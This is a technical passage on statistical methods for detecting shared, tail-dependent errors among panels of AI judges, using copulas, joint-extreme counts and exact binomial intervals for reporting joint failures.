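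AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the research group's own summary, compares 14.8 with 2.8, but the two figures come from different versions of the data. In the original data, 9.7% of the verdicts were missing, mostly because of formatting problems. After the researchers recovered many of these, the majority vote's maximum error fell from 14.8 to 4.8, so the fair comparison is 4.8 against the veto's 2.8. The researchers also chose the four-vote threshold using the same human labels, which favours the veto.

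Even with the veto, the panel rejected only 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote. It accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. If 7.5% of the feedback is invalid, the panel wrongly accepts about 5.2% of all items and wrongly rejects about 4.2%. These errors nearly cancel, so the estimated share of valid feedback is only one percentage point too high, although more than 9% of the verdicts are wrong. The veto is useful for comparing models, but the cancellation doesn't help a student who receives invalid feedback.

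All 14 judges missed the same 26% or so of the invalid feedback (a figure caption in the paper puts it at 29%). If each judge missed 80% of it independently, all 14 would miss the same item only 4.4% of the time. A Gaussian copula with a latent correlation of about 0.4 would raise this to 27%, and that copula has no tail dependence, so the joint failures do not require it. An error that a judge makes on 80% of invalid items is also not extreme among those items.

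### Copulas for one-sided errors

A panel can be lenient without contradicting the Student-t copula, because leniency is part of each judge's marginal distribution, which the copula does not describe. *Implicit Copulas* (2021) notes that elliptical copulas such as the t have equally strong dependence in both tails, so the t copula would be contradicted if judges shared their most generous errors more often than their harshest ones.

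Shared errors could be mostly generous on one task, because of features such as padded lists, and mostly harsh on another. Rao and Callison-Burch found that most judges were stricter than human raters on graded scales, while Jain and colleagues found the opposite for pass-or-fail verdicts on feedback. If we pooled the two kinds of task, the errors could look symmetrical even though they weren't in either kind, and a t copula might fit only because of the pooling.

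The Gumbel copula can represent shared generosity. For two judges it is

C(u, v) = exp(−[(−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ]^(1/θ)),

where θ = 1 means independence and larger values mean stronger dependence. Its upper tail dependence is 2 − 2^(1/θ) and its lower tail dependence is zero. *The realized copula of volatility* (2026), a study of how financial volatilities move together, estimated θ at about 1.48, which gives an upper coefficient of 0.40. The Clayton copula links only the lower extremes, so it can represent shared harshness. We can also turn either copula upside down by replacing each rank u with 1 − u. *Coupling couples with copulas* (2016), on partners' attitudes to risk, uses both the ordinary and the reversed Gumbel copula.

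The choice makes a visible difference. Suppose two judges grade 10,000 answers, so that each has 100 errors in its most generous 1% and 100 in its harshest 1%. The table shows how many would coincide under four copulas with the same overall rank correlation (Kendall's tau of 0.32):

| Copula | Shared errors, most generous 1% | Shared errors, harshest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 12 | 12 |
| Student-t, ν = 4 | 28 | 28 |
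| Gumbel | 41 | 6 |
| Clayton | 2 | 49 |

If the Gumbel copula were correct, this t copula would predict too few shared generous errors and nearly five times too many shared harsh ones. Someone using the panel to select answers would then underestimate the risk of shared generous errors, which are the ones that matter for selection.

The usual forms of the Gumbel and Clayton copulas for larger panels give every pair of judges the same dependence, which is unrealistic if some judges come from the same model family. The skewed t copula instead has a separate correlation for each pair. In the version that Demarta and McNeil introduced, a small shared divisor both spreads the judges' errors, as in the ordinary t copula, and shifts them in a chosen direction. This would suit an item that confuses every judge but mostly makes them too generous.

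A good fit would still not explain why the errors coincide. *Impact of non-stationarity on estimating and modeling empirical copulas* (2015) fitted a skewed t copula to daily stock returns and found 3.3 degrees of freedom. The estimate rose to 8.0 after the returns were rescaled to allow for calm and turbulent periods, which means that mixing different periods had produced much of the apparent link between extremes. A benchmark can similarly mix clear and confusing questions. Asymmetry does not explain the items that every model gets wrong either, since the Clayton copula barely improved on the Gaussian for Chen's 67 models.

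### Confident errors that other judges repeat

A user is least likely to check a verdict that a judge gives with high confidence. Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether other judges would catch errors in such verdicts. In September 2026 they compared three language-model judges with Jev, a "decision model" that gives a probability for each permitted answer but writes no text. They later added a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider. Because decision models work differently from the other three judges, we might expect them to make different mistakes.

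Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of texts with graded scales, 84 in all. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these errors, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. The expected rate was 50.3%, based on how often each model gave the same wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and correct grade. For the Decider's errors, the models repeated the wrong answer in 218 of 252 verdicts (86.5%), against an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors.

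This limits a common way of saving money, in which a cheap judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a better one. When Jev judged first and passed the rest to one of the three original language models, the combination never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even with the confidence threshold chosen in hindsight.

Some of these errors may lie in the human grades. Of Jev's 84 confident errors, 72 were on texts with several human raters, and the raters had disagreed on 62 of those. In such cases, the judges may have shared a reasonable minority opinion.

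The repeated errors suggest that judges fail together even when one of them seems sure, but they can't be used to estimate λ, because Rao and Callison-Burch selected errors by confidence, not size, and counted whether another judge gave the same wrong answer. On essays by language learners, the language models were wrong in all 36 verdicts they gave on the Decider's confident errors. In 20 of these, they gave an even lower grade than the Decider, so their larger errors did not count as repeats.

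A very high repetition rate would not favour the t copula over the Gaussian, even if confidence did measure how extreme an error is. Suppose two pass-or-fail judges are like Kohli's average pair, each wrong on 32.5% of items. Under the Gaussian copula that matches this pair, when one judge's hidden score is at its worst 1% point, the other judge is also wrong 87% of the time. At the worst 0.1% point, this rises to 95%. Under the matching t copula with four degrees of freedom, the figures are lower, at 84% and 88%. The repetition rate includes mild errors by the second judge, whereas tail dependence concerns whether that judge's error is also extreme.

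## How to test for tail dependence in judge scores

Testing for tail dependence requires the size of each judge's errors and enough graded answers for rare errors to coincide. Published data rarely meet both conditions. For example, Li and colleagues released the votes of 32 judges on items that many people had labelled, but each vote is a category such as "contradiction", not a score.

### What clear evidence looks like

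Financial data suggest what to look for in judge scores. Mallela and Leonelli (2026), in *Crashing Together, Rallying Apart*, studied the daily returns of 13 cryptocurrencies over 2,076 days. They used a volatility model to adjust for calm and turbulent periods, then measured how often two currencies had their worst days together. They compared this to the frequency expected under a Gaussian copula with the same correlations.

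| Pair | Observed χ(u), 90th to 99th percentile | Gaussian, 90th percentile | Gaussian, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin and Ethereum | about 0.65 throughout | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Bitcoin and Tron | about 0.45 throughout | 0.33 | 0.15 |

The shape of the curve matters more than its height. A higher correlation would raise the Gaussian curve for Bitcoin and Ethereum to 0.65 at the 90th percentile, but that curve would still fall to about 0.5 at the 99th, while the observed curve stays flat.

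Even here, the most extreme data are thin, with only about 21 days in each currency's worst 1%. Bitcoin and Ethereum shared about 14 of these days, while the Gaussian copula predicts about 8. That gap is much more convincing because the curves had already separated at milder cutoffs. Days that were among the worst 5% for all 13 currencies were about eight times as common as the Gaussian copula predicts. Days among the worst 1% for all 13 were about thirty times as common as predicted, but Mallela and Leonelli point out that this figure is based on three days.

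A curve that stays flat up to the 99th percentile shows that the Gaussian copula is wrong over the range we can observe, though it doesn't prove that the curve stays flat beyond that point. Evidence about the observable range is usually what a risk manager needs, and the same standard would be reasonable for AI judges.

### Collecting fine-grained scores

All the judges should score the same answers on the same wide scale. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the scoring range affects a judge's scores, and that narrow or shifted ranges often distort them most.

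A single score from a judge is coarse and somewhat random. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes an experiment in which the same judge scored each response ten times. At least one score in five differed from the judge's most frequent score for that response.

We can get finer scores by averaging the scores a judge might give, weighted by their probabilities, as *TrustJudge* (2025) recommends. Suppose a judge gives one answer an 8 with probability 60% and a 9 with probability 40%, and gives another an 8 with probability 60% and a 3 with probability 40%. The most likely score is 8 for both answers, but the averages are 8.4 and 6.

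*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to obtain these probabilities. If the judge gives a score without reasoning, we can read the probability of each score from the model's output. If it reasons first, the probabilities depend on the reasoning it happened to write, so we have to run it many times and count how often it gives each score.

Averaging also changes the dependence we are testing. Suppose two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.3, and half of each judge's error variance is random variation between runs. Averaging many runs removes that half and raises the correlation to 0.6. If the real panel will run each judge only once, we should test single scores as well.

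The reference grades should come from people or from an exact check, never from the panel. At least two people should grade each answer independently, because the second grade provides a check on the first.

### From errors to ranks

We subtract the reference grade from each score to get signed errors, then rank each judge's errors from harshest to most generous. Breaking ties at random can hide real tail dependence. Suppose two judges make the same maximum error on the same 200 answers. If we choose each judge's 100 most extreme errors from these by separate random draws, only about 50 answers will be in both groups.

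It is safer to give tied errors the same rank and place cutoffs only between groups of ties. If 3% of a judge's errors share the maximum value, we can't learn from the data what happens in the judge's top 1% of errors.

Some judges' scores allow very few usable cutoffs. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) used a scale from 1 to 10 to score solutions to research-level maths problems. Two GPT-OSS models spread their scores widely, while Qwen3-235B scored most solutions close to 10. A histogram of each judge's scores will show this problem before anyone pays for thousands of reference grades.

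### Counting joint extremes

To estimate χ(u), we count the answers on which both judges' errors are above their own u-quantiles and divide by the number on which the first judge's error is. We do the same for answers that both judges grade far too harshly, and for the two opposite corners, where one judge is far too generous and the other far too harsh. With 20,000 answers and ρ = 0.5, a t copula with ν = 4 predicts about six answers in total in the two opposite corners at the 1% level, while the Gaussian copula predicts practically none.

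We can compute confidence intervals by resampling the answers, as Kohli did 10,000 times for the number of effective votes. For each resample, we draw answers with replacement, keep all the judges' scores for an answer together, and recompute the ranks and the curve. If the answers come in groups, such as several responses to one question, we should resample whole groups.

As Kohli notes, such intervals describe uncertainty about the items for these judges, so they do not extend to other judges or data sets. They also fail when the data contain no joint extremes, because every resample then has none and the interval shrinks to zero. An exact binomial interval avoids this.

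The main obstacle is sample size. The table gives the expected number of shared errors in the most generous 1% when ρ = 0.5. The last column gives the chance that this count will be high enough to reject the Gaussian copula at the 5% level if the t copula is correct.

| Graded answers | Gaussian | Student-t, ν = 4 | Chance of rejecting the Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 33% |
| 5,000 | 6.5 | 14.5 | 78% |
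| 20,000 | 26 | 58 | nearly 100% |

With 1,000 answers, we would need at least four joint extremes to reject the Gaussian copula, and the t copula produces that many only a third of the time. A typical benchmark is therefore too small for this test, and finding no excess of joint extremes would be weak evidence against tail dependence.

A panel of nine judges has 36 pairs, and combining their counts gives a steadier estimate. But all the pairs grade the same answers, so they provide far less information than 36 independent pairs would. Testing each pair in all four corners also means running 144 tests, about seven of which would look significant at the 5% level by chance, so we should choose the main comparison before looking at the results.

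### Why not just estimate λ?

It is tempting to reduce the whole curve to an estimate of λ, but the estimate depends heavily on where we decide the tail begins. *Nonparametric estimator of the tail dependence coefficient* (2021) treats this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Take 20,000 answers and the same t copula, for which λ is 0.25:

| Errors we count as extreme | True χ(u) | Typical sampling error |
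|---|---|---|
| Most generous 10% | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| Most generous 1% | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Most generous 0.1% | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The mildest cutoff gives a precise estimate of the wrong number, and the strictest gives a very imprecise estimate of nearly the right one.

Smoothing the data first does not solve the problem, because the usual smooth estimates of a copula have λ = 0 whatever the data look like, as *Investigating Extreme Dependences* warns. Kiriliouk, Segers and Warchoł (2014) explain in *Nonparametric estimation of extremal dependence* that other measures can help separate tail dependence from tail independence. Leonelli and Gamerman estimate where the tail starts along with the rest of the model and report a probability for each kind of dependence, which reflects the uncertainty better than a yes or no. But for most readers, the curve with its intervals is the most useful result.

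### Comparing copulas on new answers

The next step is to fit several copulas to some of the answers and test them on the rest. The candidates should include the Gaussian, the t, and the Gumbel and Clayton copulas, the last two in both their standard form and rotated by 180 degrees. We should also test a mixture of clear and confusing items with no tail dependence, since that is the most plausible rival explanation. If many scores are tied, we should fit the probabilities of the actual combinations of grades instead of ranks.

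We can split the answers into five parts and hold out each part in turn, so that every answer is held out once. We can then compare the average log-probability that each copula assigns to the held-out answers. This average mostly reflects ordinary answers, though, so the copula with the highest average can still fit the corners badly. We should therefore also simulate many test sets from each fitted copula and compare the simulated counts in all four corners with the real ones.

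Similar counts in the two corners where both judges err in the same direction, with some answers in the corners where they err in opposite directions, would favour the t copula. An excess only where both judges are too generous would favour a Gumbel copula or a common cause.

### Mixed difficulty

A mixture of easy and hard items can look like tail dependence, as in the earlier example where 5% of items were confusing and λ was 0. With 20,000 answers, each judge would have 200 errors in its most generous 1%, and about 40 of these would coincide. The errors in the example are uncorrelated, but they coincide more often than under a Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.5, which would predict only 26.

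We can check for this by plotting χ(u) separately for easy and hard items. Among the 1,000 confusing answers, each judge has ten errors in its most generous 1%, and on average only 0.1 of them would coincide. Kohli's shuffling test also works if we count joint extremes instead of calculating the average correlation. In this example, the shuffled data would still have about 40 joint extremes, so difficulty alone would explain the observed count.

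Whether to remove the effect of question difficulty depends on the purpose of the test. A hospital estimating how often a panel will approve bad advice should leave it in, because patients will ask hard questions too. A developer should remove it to find out whether the judges share a flaw and whether replacing one would help. Mallela and Leonelli similarly removed a shared influence when they adjusted for volatility, although investors can still lose money in a volatile month.

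An estimate that does not control for difficulty applies only to a similar mix of items. If the number of confusing answers in the example doubled to 2,000, χ(u) at the 99th percentile would fall from 0.20 to 0.10, even though the judges had not changed. Kasa and colleagues also point out that we may count difficulty twice if we estimate correlation from a mixture of easy and hard questions and then combine it with separate error rates for each question.

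The measure of difficulty must also come from outside the panel. Disagreement between people is a reasonable choice, but it misses items that are easy for people and misleading for models. The error rate of other AI models would capture those items, but adjusting for it can remove the shared failures we are looking for. For example, if a padded list fools every model, that answer will count as hard because the other models also misjudged it.

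### Errors in the reference

A few wrong reference grades can make tail dependence look very strong. Suppose 100 of the 20,000 reference grades are five points too low and the judges' own errors are small. Those 100 answers will be among every judge's 200 most generous "errors", so χ(u) at the 99th percentile will be at least 0.5.

The joint extremes are few enough to recheck by hand. New graders should see neither the judges' scores nor the original reference. They should also regrade some answers on which only one judge was extreme and a random sample of the rest. Rechecking only the joint extremes could lower their count but not raise it, because it would miss cases where a wrong reference had hidden a shared error.

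Afrin and Shihab prove that independent noise in a single reference adds the same amount to the covariance between every pair of judges' errors, just as a shared error would. Measuring the two judges' errors against separate, independent references removes this added covariance. The proof only covers covariance, but the same design should also remove false dependence between extremes.

If the joint extremes remain after this change, isolated mistakes in the references are unlikely to explain them. If they disappear, the result is ambiguous, because noise in two separate references can also hide a real link. The check fails if the references err together, or if confusing answers make both unreliable on the same answers. Good pairs of references are also hard to find. When Afrin and Shihab compared two AI models as references, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems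 and −0.21 on open-ended questions.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, tries to measure how far a reference shares the judges' errors, using at least two judges and two references. This is impossible with any number of references if every score is on a coarse ordered scale, such as 1 to 5. If only the judges' scores are coarse, the method needs at least three references with continuous scores. Sunkavalli tried it on two real panels, one of human raters and one of models from six providers. Both failed a preliminary check of the method's assumptions, so the method has not yet produced a valid estimate for a real panel.

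### The ends of the scale

A limited scale links judges' errors because it caps their size. On a scale from 1 to 10, a judge can overrate an answer by nine points if it deserves a 1, but by only one point if it deserves a 9. Every judge's largest overestimates will therefore tend to fall on the worst answers.

This happens even with judges that ignore the answers. Suppose two judges independently pick scores from 1 to 10 at random, and the reference grades are also evenly spread. Each judge scores 3% of answers at least eight points too high. When one judge does this, the other does too about 17% of the time, and the overall correlation between their errors is 0.5. Both results come from subtracting the same reference grade from the two judges' scores.

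If two judges give every answer a 10, their errors are identical and χ(u) is 1 wherever we can calculate it. Both judges are too generous, but the reference grades alone determine which errors are largest.

To check for this, we can rank errors only among answers with the same reference grade. The random judges' errors then become independent, as they should be. For judges that often give the maximum score, we can measure how often both give a 10 to answers with a reference grade of 3, and compare this with the rate each fitted copula predicts. We cannot determine from the data which of those errors would have been larger on a longer scale.

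### Reporting joint failures directly

Most evaluators do not have 20,000 reference grades, and many do not need to choose a copula. They can define a joint failure in advance, such as every judge passing an answer that should fail, and report its rate with an exact binomial interval. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* does this for the MATH-500 problems that every model failed, and its interval is valid whichever copula is correct.

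An interval is just as necessary when there are no failures. Suppose a panel has no joint failures in 300 answers. If the true rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994.

The data are therefore compatible with a joint failure rate of up to about 1%. We can estimate this upper limit quickly by dividing 3 by the number of answers.

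Kasa and colleagues use a different kind of guarantee, with a similar limit. If the answers come in random order, the chance that the first 300 contain no joint failure and the next one is a joint failure is at most 1 in 301. They prove that, without further assumptions, no deterministic rule based only on the number of past failures can guarantee a risk below 1/(n + 1) after n answers.

The report should also break the results down by stakes, using labels that someone assigned without seeing the judges' grades. Suppose 30 of the 300 answers were high-stakes:

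| Stakes | Answers | Joint failures | One-sided 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 270 | 0 | 1.1% |
| High | 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| All | 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

The overall limit of 1% is weak evidence about the high-stakes answers, where the panel could be failing together almost 10% of the time. One joint failure among the 30 high-stakes answers would raise that 10% limit to about 15%. Lowering it to 1% would require 299 high-stakes answers without a joint failure, and lowering it to 0.1% would require about 3,000.

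If three judges each wrongly pass 5% of high-stakes answers and their errors are independent, all three will wrongly pass the same answer only 0.0125% of the time. A test with 30 answers is too small to support that figure.

An exact interval assumes that the answers are a random sample of the ones we care about and that they fail independently. If many answers concern the same document, the interval will be too narrow, and we should resample whole documents or use one answer from each. It is usually a good idea to include extra high-stakes answers, but we then have to weight the high-stakes and other answers by their real frequencies when calculating the overall rate.

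A panel that decides by majority vote can be wrong even when some of its judges are right. For each level of stakes, the evaluator should therefore report the majority's error rate, with its own interval, alongside the joint failure rate.
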